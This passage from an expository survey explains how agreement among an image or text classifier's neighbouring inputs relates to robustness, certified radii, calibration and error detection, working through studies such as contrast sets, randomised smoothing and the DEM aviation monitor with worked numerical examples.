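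Zhang and Sun argue that demanding robustness makes the overlap worse. If every neighbour must get the label of the original input, the classifier is in effect learning a blurred version of the data, in which each input's label spreads over its neighbourhood. Near a border between classes, labels from both sides spread over the same inputs. Zhang and Sun prove that this blurring can never lower the Bayes error. On two small artificial datasets, with a radius of 0.15 on each feature, the Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% and from 5.39% to 9.66%.

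They use the same reasoning to calculate an upper limit on the share of inputs that any classifier could get right while being provably stable. On all four datasets they tried, this limit fell as the radius grew. For CIFAR-10 it was 67.49%, while the best method by 2023 had reached 62.84%. Their main CIFAR-10 experiments allowed each colour value to change by at most 2 steps out of 255.

Some researchers reasonably object to applying this to photographs, arguing that the classes in real image datasets are well separated, so a small change hardly ever crosses a true border. Zhang and Sun reply that when people relabelled CIFAR-10, more than a third of the images did not get a single fixed label. This shows that some of the pictures are ambiguous, but not that an invisible change of colour turns a cat into a dog. Zhang and Sun's ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 also depends on an estimate of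 how each class is distributed over images of 3,072 colour values each, which is very hard to make accurately. The general argument about borders is therefore more secure than that figure.

Researchers seldom know the right label of each neighbour. As Zhang and Sun note, the usual tests use the original input's label instead. A low score near a border between classes can therefore mean either that the classifier is unstable or that it is correctly changing its prediction because the right label has changed.

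### Edits that are meant to change the label

Changing a single word in a text can reverse the right answer, and some researchers deliberately choose neighbours where this happens. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test inputs by hand, usually to change the right label. They call the edited versions of an input its contrast set. In one task, a model decides whether a comment supports a claim. When "Should uniforms be worn at school" is changed to "Should uniforms be banned at school", a comment that opposed the original claim supports the edited one.

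The edits in a contrast set typically change the right label, whereas adversarial examples leave it unchanged. High agreement across a contrast set is therefore a bad sign, because a model that gives the original and an edit the same label when their right labels differ must be wrong on at least one of them. The test therefore needs the right labels. Gardner and colleagues measure consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets the original and every edit right.

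"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" (2020) made small edits to test examples from ten language tasks and tested models that were strong at the time but have long since been overtaken. In every task, accuracy was lower on the edited examples than on the originals, by 5 to 26 percentage points. The edits were not much harder for people. When the researchers tested themselves on four of the tasks, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

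Consistency is hard to interpret by itself, because a more accurate model will get more pairs right even by chance. The last column below is the product of the two accuracies, which is the consistency to expect if success on an original were independent of success on its edit. All three tasks have one edit per original.

| Task | Originals right | Edits right | Both right | Both right if unrelated |
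|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Reading comprehension (ROPES) | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 15.5% |
| Sentence structure | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 29.8% |

The sentence-structure model, which had to decide which word a phrase belongs to, did much worse than chance would suggest. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last phrase goes with "ate", and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", with "spaghetti". Gardner and colleagues found that the model almost always made the same choice whatever came after "with", so it usually got at most one of each pair right.

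Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, turn this kind of comparison into a score. They count the ways of distributing a model's right answers over the pairs and calculate the chance that an equally accurate model would be no more consistent. The chance was 97.8% for the reading-comprehension model and close to zero for the sentence-structure model, although both got about 17% of pairs fully right. The calculation treats all inputs as equally difficult, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

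Even careful edits do not always change the label as intended. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examined 529 pairs of reviews in which crowd workers had tried to change the opinion of the food or the service. In 89 pairs, most of the five people who labelled each review saw no such change. The researchers had deliberately included more failed edits than usual. Screening the pairs with two language models raised the share of correct pairs from 83% to 94%, but also removed half of the correct pairs.

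Edits written by a language model may also be too easy. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), accuracy was often higher on contrast sets generated by GPT-4o than on the original test set.

A contrast set can reveal problems but can't rule them out. Gardner and colleagues point out that a model may classify every edited input in the set correctly and still fail on edits the set doesn't include.

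### Changes an application will really meet

For a classifier in use, the most relevant neighbours are the inputs it could easily have received instead. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, propose modelling these inputs directly. If an insurer's model rejects an applicant who then challenges the decision, the insurer would like to show that slightly different figures would have led to the same result.

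Their method has three steps:

1. For the input in question, describe which errors or changes are likely, and how likely each one is. A temperature sensor may be less accurate in hot weather, for example, so the description can differ from one input to another.
2. Draw many altered inputs at random from that description.
3. Run the classifier on them and count how often the label stays the same.

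The result is agreement, with likely changes counting for more than unlikely ones.

Other researchers had proposed a simpler measure, the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. Scher and Trügler show that this is not enough, because it ignores the shape of the boundary between labels and the direction of the likely changes. Suppose an input has two features, the noise on each follows a bell curve, and the nearest point of the boundary is at distance 1. The noise is more likely to change the label if the boundary is a circle centred on the input than if it is a straight line on one side.

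| Boundary near the input | Typical noise towards the boundary (standard deviation) | Chance that the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 1 | 16% |
| Two lines meeting at a right angle, each at distance 1 | 1 on each feature | 29% |
| One straight line | 0.5 | 2% |
| One straight line | 2 | 31% |

The distance is the same in all four cases, but the chance of a different label varies more than tenfold.

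Scher and Trügler found that the two measures also ranked real predictions differently. They tested both measures on a dataset of iris flowers and one of radar signals from the upper atmosphere, drawing 10,000 altered inputs for each prediction. How closely the measures matched depended on how much noise the researchers assumed. Letting the errors in different features rise and fall together also changed the results for the flowers, but made little difference for the radar signals.

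Those two tests used invented noise, but the third example used measured uncertainty. A small neural network used ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at the airport in Graz, Austria, would be below 10 kilometres. The weather data came with ten alternative versions for each hour, which showed how uncertain each variable was and how the errors were related. Many predictions had a chance close to 1 of keeping the same label, and none had a chance below 0.5. These chances could not be calculated from the distance to the boundary alone, because that distance does not show how likely the weather data are to be wrong by that amount.

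Scher and Trügler warn that their approach suits only inputs with few features, because no sample can cover all the possible changes to an input with many. This is a serious problem for finding rare changes that alter the label. It matters less for estimating an average, because the random error in an estimated share depends on the number of samples, not the number of features. For photographs and text, the first step of the method is probably the harder one, because there is usually no equivalent of the ten versions of the weather to show which changes are likely.

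## What agreement among sampled neighbours guarantees

Karr and colleagues could check all 404 neighbours of a DNA read, but for most inputs researchers have to estimate agreement from a random sample of neighbours. As in an opinion poll, the estimate can differ by chance from the agreement among all neighbours.

### How far off the estimate can be

If the true agreement is a and the sample contains n neighbours, the estimate is typically off by about √(a(1 − a)/n). At a true agreement of 0.90, that is 0.03 for 100 neighbours and 0.003 for 10,000. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) point out in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* that the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, however many pixels the image has. Even so, their estimates for small image networks took about 10,000 samples per image to settle.

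The formula isn't useful when every sampled neighbour agrees, because a = 1 gives an error of zero. Instead, we can calculate how large the true flip rate (the share of neighbours with a different label) could plausibly be. If the flip rate is q, the chance that all n sampled neighbours keep the label is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a flip rate of 3% and 100 neighbours, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So at 95% confidence, 100 agreeing neighbours rule out only flip rates above about 3%.

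| Sampled neighbours, all agreeing | Highest flip rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

The first row uses the sample size from Zhong and colleagues' label-only detector. Except for the smallest samples, the limit is very close to 3/n, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many runs. But a single flip is enough to prove that the region contains a point with a different label.

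The confidence level applies to one input at a time. If someone checks 1,000 photographs with 100 neighbours each, and every photograph has a flip rate of 3%, about 48 will still show no flips. The limit also applies only to the kind of neighbour sampled, such as copies with added noise.

### The average case and the worst case

Han and colleagues define average-case robustness as the share of a region around an input in which the model gives the same label as it gives the input. This equals agreement when random noise defines the region. Worst-case robustness is a stricter, yes-or-no property that requires the same label at every point in the region. Suppose the model gives a different label in 1% of the region around one photograph and in 99% of the region around another. Both fail the worst-case test, but random noise would rarely change the first photograph's label and would almost always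 change the second's.

Whether average-case or worst-case robustness matters depends on where the changes to the input come from. Sensor noise isn't chosen to cause errors, so average-case robustness is the natural measure for it. Worst-case robustness matters against an attacker, who can search for a misclassified neighbour and needs only one. Random sampling can estimate average-case robustness. It can also disprove worst-case robustness, but can't prove it, however many sampled neighbours agree.

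Han and colleagues also worked out how to estimate the average without taking thousands of samples. With two classes, their method goes as follows:

1. Take the gap between the two logits at the input, which is the margin.
2. Divide it by the length of its gradient, meaning how fast the gap changes when the input moves in the steepest direction. If the gap keeps changing at that rate, the result is the distance to the boundary between the classes.
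3. Divide again by σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. This gives the number of standard deviations between the input and the boundary.
4. Look up Φ of that number. Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations, and here it is the estimated agreement.

In the earlier example, "cat" led "dog" by a margin of 2.0. Ignoring the fox, suppose this margin shrinks by up to 4 for each unit of distance. The boundary is then 0.5 away, and with σ = 0.25 the agreement is Φ(2), or 0.977. If the margin shrinks by up to 8 per unit, the boundary is 0.25 away and the agreement is Φ(1), or 0.841. Two inputs with the same margin can therefore have different agreement, so agreement can in principle provide information that the margin doesn't.

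With more than two classes, noise can push an image across several boundaries at once, so adding up the chances of crossing each boundary would count some noisy copies more than once. Han and colleagues avoid this by using a multivariate normal distribution whose correlations come from the angles between the boundaries. The estimate is exact if the logits are linear functions of the input. For other networks it is an approximation that gets worse as the noise grows, because the boundaries can curve more over a larger region. A second version of the estimator averages the logit gaps and their gradients over a few noisy copies, which works better for wider neighbourhoods.

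Both versions came close to the sampled values at low noise levels, and the second was more accurate. For 50 CIFAR-10 images on a graphics processor, the first version took 2 seconds and the second took 6, while sampling 10,000 copies of each image took nearly 20 minutes. Softmax confidence was a poor estimate of agreement, partly because it does not depend on the noise level the user chooses.

However, the formula gives no confidence limit for a real network. The 3% limit from 100 clean samples holds for any classifier, but the formula's accuracy depends on the boundaries being nearly flat over the range of the noise.

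### Why random neighbours miss the worst ones

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If we scale these values to run from 0 to 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, the distance between the original and a noisy copy is about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. If the boundary to another class is flat and 0.5 away from the original, the noisy copies are eleven times as far away as the boundary, so one might expect many of them to cross it.

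Almost none of the noisy copies cross the boundary, because only movement straight towards it counts. In that direction the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, like the noise on any single pixel value. Nearly all of the noise's typical length of 5.5 comes from the 3,071 other directions, which run parallel to the boundary. To cross, a copy must move more than five standard deviations towards the boundary, which has a probability of 1 − Φ(5), or about one in 3.5 million. A sample of 10,000 noisy copies would contain none that cross 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can find the right direction has to move the image only slightly more than 0.5.

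Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran this calculation backwards. They started from μ, the share of noisy copies that a classifier gets wrong, and inferred the distance d from the original to the nearest error:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. The formula is exact for a flat boundary. If a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, its nearest error is 0.23 away. For an input with only three values, a typical copy would be 0.17 away, so an error at 0.23 would be unremarkable. With 3,072 values, a typical copy is 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far away as the nearest error. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples don't require strangely shaped boundaries, since they are about as close as one would expect from the errors networks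 make under ordinary noise.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with an attack that follows the network's gradients. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. The formula was least accurate for a network trained on adversarial examples, whose errors were further away than predicted.

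Single images can depart from the formula much more. In one case, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts the nearest such error at 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one reasonably close to this, at 0.189. But when Ford and colleagues allowed any wrong label, the attack found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, ten times closer than the formula suggests. So the formula is a decent guide to typical images, but it doesn't set a minimum distance to the nearest bad neighbour.

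As a rough guide, if 100 copies sampled at σ = 0.1 all agree, a flat boundary is probably at least 0.19 away. If 10,000 agree, that distance rises only to 0.34. More sampling steadily narrows the estimate of the average, but the worst-case distance to the boundary grows very slowly.

### Voting over a region

The labels a classifier gives to neighbouring inputs can replace its original prediction instead of being used to judge it. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, proposed this as a defence against adversarial examples. They had noticed that such examples tend to lie just past a decision boundary. When they altered a handwritten 0 so that a network classified it as another digit, then sampled 10,000 points around the altered image, the network usually labelled most of those points 0.

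Their classifier has three steps:

1. Draw 1,000 points at random from a box around the input, in which every pixel value can change by up to r.
2. Run an ordinary, unmodified network on each point.
3. Return the most common label.

To choose r, they increased it in steps of 0.01 and stopped just before the vote became less accurate than the network alone on 5,000 held-out images. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this gave an r of 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.02 for CIFAR-10.

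On ordinary test images, the vote was right exactly as often as the network alone (99.4% of the time on digits and 90.1% on CIFAR-10), so it corrected no more mistakes than it introduced. This isn't surprising given how they chose r, but it is a first hint that polling the neighbours does little to reduce ordinary errors.

The results on manipulated images were very different. One strong attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, fooled the CIFAR-10 network every time and the vote only 2.6% of the time. An attack that changes a few pixels by a lot still fooled the vote 78% of the time. When Cao and Gong pushed images well past the boundary instead of stopping just beyond it, they fooled the vote every time on both datasets, though they had to change the digits about 70% more and the CIFAR-10 images about twice as much. Some of the altered digits were then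 hard for people to read. They built their attacks against the underlying network because the vote provides no gradient to follow, so an attack designed for the vote itself might need smaller changes.

The vote made at least the attacks tested harder, but it came with no proof that an image was safe from any attack.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, supplied a proof for a similar vote. Their neighbours are copies with bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value, and the smoothed classifier returns the label that the underlying network gives most often to such copies. Let p be the share of all possible copies that get the winning label. (If the network gives the original image that label too, p is the agreement.) Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote has the same winner for every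 image within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original, provided that p is above one half. With σ = 0.25, the radius is as follows:

| Share of copies with the winning label | Radius |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 |

This is the formula of Ford and colleagues again, with 1 − p as the error rate. It holds because a flat boundary is the worst case. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph get the label "cat". An attacker who moves the photograph a little moves the whole cloud of copies with it, and wants as many of them as possible to lose that label. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all the networks that label 90% of the original cloud "cat", the most vulnerable has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. For that network, a move of length d lowers the share labelled "cat" to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) − d/σ). The share reaches one half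 when d is 0.32, and until then "cat" is still the majority label. For any other network, the same move would lower the share by no more than this. Nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about the network than p.

This proof holds even though random noise hardly ever finds the worst neighbour, because a rare neighbour that changes the network's label for one image can't change the outcome of a vote among millions of copies.

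Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, report the label and the radius that follows from the limit. Otherwise decline to answer.

Sampling error limits how large the radius can be. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.99993, and at σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.95. With only 100 copies, the radius would be at most 0.38 at the same σ.

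The guarantee applies only to the result of the vote. The theorem assumes nothing about the underlying network, which may well give a different label to an image 0.01 away from the original. If p is 0.99, the network gives other labels to 1% of the noisy copies. Someone who certifies a photograph this way but then uses the network's own predictions has no guarantee.

The vote also needn't be right. The classifier that always answers "cat" has p = 1 for every input, so its vote never changes at any distance. For this reason Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the vote is both right and provably stable up to a given radius. They can calculate it only because they know the right labels. These are their results for ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

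| Radius | Right | Right and certified | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. A radius of 0.5 is small. In an image with about 150,000 colour values, it allows 1,000 of them to change by about 4 steps out of 255 each.

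The method also requires a network that can classify noisy images. At σ = 0.25, a typical noisy copy of an ImageNet photograph is nearly 100 away from the original and is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Taking a vote over 100 copies without certifying the result took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of photographs because the leading label wasn't far enough ahead.

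### A threshold for aircraft

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024), short for "DNN Enable Monitor", keeps the network's original answer and uses neighbouring inputs to decide whether a person should check it. The method is intended for aviation, where regulators expect evidence that dangerous failures are extremely rare. It draws random neighbours whose pixel values each differ from the input's by at most ε, and counts how many get the same label as the input. If the count exceeds a set threshold, the system accepts the label. Otherwise, it flags the input as suspicious.

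Choosing ε and the threshold takes most of the work. Katz and colleagues took CIFAR-10 test images that a network had classified correctly and used an attack to make manipulated versions, changing each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range. They counted hits among 1,000 neighbours of every image, original or manipulated, for values of ε from 0.001 to 0.15. Then they tried every combination of ε and threshold and kept the one with the best score, giving a weight of 0.7 to catching manipulated images and 0.3 to accepting genuine ones. They did this separately for each label because the typical number of hits differed a lot between labels.

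They tested the result on held-out images and compared it with LID, a detector based on activity inside the network. The figures below are for four of the ten labels, using a ResNet network.

| Network's label | Genuine accepted, DEM | Genuine accepted, LID | Manipulated flagged, DEM | Manipulated flagged, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frog | 99% | 76% | 99% | 54% |
| ship | 88% | 79% | 96% | 57% |
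| horse | 65% | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| cat | 51% | 74% | 91% | 52% |

DEM detected far more of the manipulated images for every label, but for some labels it also flagged up to half of the genuine ones. It worked best for frogs, and Han and colleagues also found that their CIFAR-10 network was much more robust on frogs than on some other classes. These differences are a good reason to set a separate threshold for each label.

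The flags are less useful when manipulated images are rare. Suppose one in a thousand images that the network labels "cat" is manipulated. At the rates in the table, only about one flagged image in 540 would be manipulated, and people would have to check nearly half of all images with that label. For "frog", about one flagged image in 11 would be manipulated. Katz and colleagues also tried two thresholds, sending only images with a middling number of hits to a person. They aimed for a precision of 80% to 85%, but their formula for precision in effect assumes equal numbers of genuine and manipulated images.

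Katz and colleagues say the success rates for some labels are high enough for aerospace rules, but the results as a whole are not. Even the first claim is hard to establish with a test of this size. The guidance they cite limits the most serious failures to a probability of one in a billion per operating hour. Even if DEM had caught all 452 manipulated images in the frog test, the true miss rate could still have been as high as about 0.7%, at 95% confidence. The overall risk also depends on how often manipulated images turn up in flight, which the test didn't measure.

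The test also leaves out ordinary mistakes. Katz and colleagues removed every image the network misclassified before any manipulation, which was 12% to 16% of the test set depending on the network. A high number of hits is therefore evidence that nobody has pushed the image across a boundary the way this attack does. DEM would still accept an ordinary mistake if all its neighbours got the same wrong label.

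### Changing the model instead of the input

All of these methods vary the input but use the same network. A prediction can also depend on chance details of training. With slightly different training data, the decision boundary might have ended up on the other side of the input, and labelling neighbours with the same network would not show this, however many were checked.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, measure this second kind of fragility. They use classifiers that learn how probable every combination of class and features is, and they ask how much these learned probabilities would have to change before the prediction changed. The input stays the same throughout. In the simplest version, they replace a fraction ε of the learned distribution with any other distribution, chosen to do as much harm as possible. The smallest ε that can change the prediction is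 its robustness. It works out as

ε = Δ / (1 + Δ),

where Δ is the gap between the two most probable classes, each taken together with the observed features.

Suppose the learned probability of "a cat with these features" is 0.06 and that of "a dog with these features" is 0.02. Then Δ is 0.04, and replacing up to 3.8% of the distribution cannot change the prediction. If the same features were a hundred times rarer, with probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002, the classifier would still be 75% confident in "cat" (if these are the only classes), but replacing 0.04% of the distribution could change its answer. By this measure, predictions for unusual inputs are therefore fragile even when the reported confidence is no lower. Agreement among neighbours can instead make such predictions look robust, as it did for the random DNA strings that Karr and colleagues tested.

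Detavernier and De Bock tested the idea on artificial data with three classes and four features, using naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent within each class. They trained the classifiers on 25 to 100 examples, sometimes drawn from a different distribution than the test data. With smaller training sets and larger differences between the distributions, the robustness scores were better at identifying correct predictions than the usual measures of uncertainty, including one minus the highest class probability. With 100 examples and the same distribution for training and testing, the two kinds of score did about equally well.

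On real data the advantage was less consistent. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) tested three versions of the score on 11 datasets. They rejected the least trusted predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the remaining ones over all rejection rates. For naive Bayes classifiers, all the scores were within a percentage point of one another. For generative forests, which combine many decision trees into one probability model, the robustness scores averaged about 0.88, while the three uncertainty measures that use a single model averaged about 0.84. Measures that retrain the classifier several times came closer, at 0.86 to 0.88. Detavernier and De Bock do not name a best measure, because the order changed with the model and the rejection rate. These models are also small and have a structure that makes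 the calculation possible, so the results may not carry over to deep networks.

A check can also vary both the model and the input. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) observe that training often produces many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Their score combines how clearly a group of such models favours one answer with how much each model's output varies when they slightly change the input's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the input. Cases with a low score go to a human expert.

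Banerjee and colleagues tested this on language tasks and tabular data, using transformers and fine-tuned large language models. Checking a group of models instead of one substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions that went unchecked, and sent only moderately more cases to the expert. They also proved, under some smoothness assumptions, that with enough models and enough sampled changes, the group's score approaches the score of the average over all such models. That removes the sampling error from the score, but as they note, models can agree and still all be wrong, and such a case may never reach the expert.

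## Whether agreement adds anything to confidence on ordinary inputs

Measuring agreement requires extra runs of the network. For error detection, these are worthwhile only if agreement ranks correct predictions above wrong ones better than softmax confidence does, or improves the ranking when combined with it. Most tests on images create neighbours by making small changes to the original that should not affect the correct label, such as a flip, a slight rotation or a little blur.

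### Comparing an image with its mirror image

An early study of agreement had promising results. In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) observed that a network's output tends to stay stable under image transformations when its answer is right and to vary when its answer is wrong. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when flipped left to right, so they ran the network on the original and flipped versions of each image and compared the two sets of probabilities.

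They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the network gives class k the probability p_k for the original and q_k for the mirror image, the divergence is

D = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k).

The divergence D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the classifier gives the original image 0.844 for "cat", 0.114 for "dog" and 0.042 for "fox". If it gives the mirror image 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, D is 0.06. If it gives the mirror image 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, D is 0.65. Checking only whether the labels agree would detect the change of label in the second case but miss the loss of confidence in the first, which D also measures. A user rejects any prediction with a divergence above some threshold.

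Comparing the outputs for an image and its mirrored copy can still be useful when the network was trained on mirrored copies, as many are. The check worked about equally well on CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without them. Bahat and colleagues explain that training pushes each version of an image towards the right class separately and doesn't force the two outputs to match.

They also built a learned detector, which works as follows:

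1. Run the classifier on the image and on altered copies of it: mirrored, in greyscale, slightly blurred, and with adjusted brightness and contrast.
2. Sort the classes by their logits for the original image, put every copy's logits in that same order, and keep only the top few.
3. Feed all these numbers to a small neural network that has learned to predict errors from labelled images the classifier never trained on.

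The table gives the AUROC of each method. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes. Dropout here means running the network dozens of times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its output varies.

| Dataset and training | Softmax confidence | Dropout | Divergence | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, ordinary | 0.806 | 0.803 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| STL-10, adversarial | 0.813 | 0.809 | 0.801 | 0.868 |
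| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 0.842 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.869 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.842 | not tested | 0.852 | 0.875 |

The divergence alone beat softmax confidence by at most 0.010, and it did worse on both networks trained on adversarial examples. The learned detector beat softmax confidence in every case, by 0.027 to 0.055. However, it was also given several of the original image's logits and trained on labelled mistakes, and neither advantage has anything to do with neighbours. Bahat and colleagues did not compare it with a detector trained in the same way on the original's logits alone, so these figures don't show how much the altered copies contributed.

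### Replacing confidence with agreement

In *Consistency Calibration*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024) replaced the reported confidence with agreement among neighbours. If 80 of 100 neighbours get the label "cat", the new confidence in "cat" is 0.80. They first made neighbours by randomly cropping and flipping CIFAR-10 images, which brought confidence much closer to accuracy. Mild colour changes helped further, but stronger ones worsened both calibration and accuracy, probably because the network could no longer recognise the images.

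They argued that agreement captures the real uncertainty of an input, and tested this on artificial data from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points, where they could calculate that uncertainty exactly. With well-chosen noise, agreement was off by 0.3% on average, slightly less than estimates from groups of points with similar confidence.

This is a favourable case, though. For two clouds of the same shape, the true probability of each class depends only on how far a point lies from the straight line between them. If the classifier has learned that line, agreement under random noise depends only on the same distance. Tuning the noise can therefore make the two numbers match, but it can't change the order of the points.

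Running a network on hundreds of noisy copies of every image is slow, so Tao and colleagues recommend running it once, adding random noise to the logits 1,000 times and counting how often each class has the highest logit. They chose the amount of noise that gave the best calibration on held-out labelled images. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for a 50-layer network.

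| Dataset | Unadjusted | Temperature scaling | Noise on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.34 | 1.38 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.52 | 5.71 | 1.25 |
| ImageNet | 3.76 | 2.09 | 1.53 |

These are large improvements in calibration, but the method no longer uses any neighbouring image. Its result depends only on the original logits, so it can't contain information that they lack. If only the top two classes matter and the noise on each logit follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the new confidence is Φ(m / (√2 σ)), where m is the margin and Φ is the bell-curve function from the noise calculations above. With a margin of 2 and σ = 1, the confidence is 0.92. It rises whenever the margin rises, so it ranks predictions in the same order as the margin does. With 1,000 draws it may rank them slightly worse, because most predictions with margins above about 4.4σ would tie at a confidence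 of 1.

Tao and colleagues found that, among CIFAR-10 predictions with a softmax confidence above 99%, the margin was much larger for right answers than for wrong ones. They explain that softmax squeezes these margins into values near 1, and that the noise spreads them out again.

In one case, a network labelled a dog "cat" with a confidence of 0.997. Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.903, noise on the logits to 0.786, and real altered copies to between 0.690 and 0.500. Lower confidence is desirable for a wrong answer, but it helps error detection only if right answers with similar scores fall less. Tao and colleagues report calibration and accuracy, not AUROC, so their results don't show whether this happens. Another standard measure, which heavily penalises giving the right class a probability near zero, got worse, rising from 96 to 141 for the 50-layer network on ImageNet. This is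 probably because a class that is never the top prediction under the noise gets a probability of exactly zero.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to catch errors should measure error detection directly instead of relying on calibration. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) supports their argument. It compared nine scores on six kinds of medical imaging and found that better calibration did not necessarily bring better error detection.

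### Six mild changes and 201 evaluations

Kalita and Singh compared agreement with confidence directly, and on a much larger scale. They made six neighbours of each image:

- a rotation of 2 degrees
- a 10% increase in brightness
- a 10% increase in contrast
- faint random noise, with a standard deviation of 1% of the pixel range
- a slight blur
- JPEG compression at quality 75

These changes are far milder than the 30-degree rotations that Zhong and colleagues allowed. To check that the changes preserved the correct label, Kalita and Singh showed 360 altered images and 60 originals to a vision-language model, which assigned all 420 to the original class.

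They calculated the agreement among the six copies and the average change in softmax confidence. Their consistency score is the average of agreement and one minus that change. If five of six copies keep the label and confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.940) / 2, or about 0.89.

The images came from CIFAR-10, STL-10, a set of landscape and street scenes in six classes, and a set of retinal scans. Kalita and Singh tested five groups of models and ran every configuration three times with different random choices, for a total of 201 evaluations. Some of the networks were convolutional, a long-established design for images, and others were vision transformers, a newer design. Many were "frozen", meaning they kept what they had learned from ImageNet and only a new last layer learned the task.

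### When a small change can flip a label

Before turning to the measurements, it helps to see what has to happen for a label to change. Kalita and Singh prove a simple inequality. Let the shift be the list of changes in the logits when somebody alters the image, and let its length be the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The label can flip only if

margin ≤ √2 × length of the shift.

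The proof takes three steps:

1. For the label to flip, some other class must catch up with the winner.
2. The winner leads every other class by at least the margin. The winner's fall and the other class's rise must therefore add up to at least the margin.
3. The shortest shift that closes the gap splits the work equally, with the winner falling by half the margin and the other class rising by half. The length of that shift is the margin divided by √2, and no shorter shift will do.

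Suppose a photograph gets logits of 5, 3 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox". The margin between the top two is 2, so the logit vector must move a distance of at least 2/√2, or about 1.41, to change the label.

| Change in the logits | New logits | Length of shift | √2 × length | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, +0.5, 0 | 4.5, 3.5, 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | still "cat" |
| −1.1, +1.1, 0 | 3.9, 4.1, 1 | 1.56 | 2.20 | flips to "dog" |
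| 0, 0, +3 | 5, 3, 4 | 3.00 | 4.24 | still "cat" |
| +2, +2, +2 | 7, 5, 3 | 3.46 | 4.90 | still "cat" |

The inequality rules out a flip in the top row. The last two rows show that a long shift allows a flip but doesn't guarantee one, because the direction also matters. The inequality holds for any classifier that picks the highest logit and for any change to the image.

### What agreement would have to add

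Whether a label flips therefore depends on the margin and the shift. We already know the margin from the original image, so any information that agreement adds must come from the shift.

Two photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog that the network mistakes for a cat, could both get logits of 5, 3 and 1. They would have the same softmax confidence, 0.867, and the same margin, so neither measure could tell them apart. Agreement could do so only if the six changes tend to move the dog's logits differently from the cat's.

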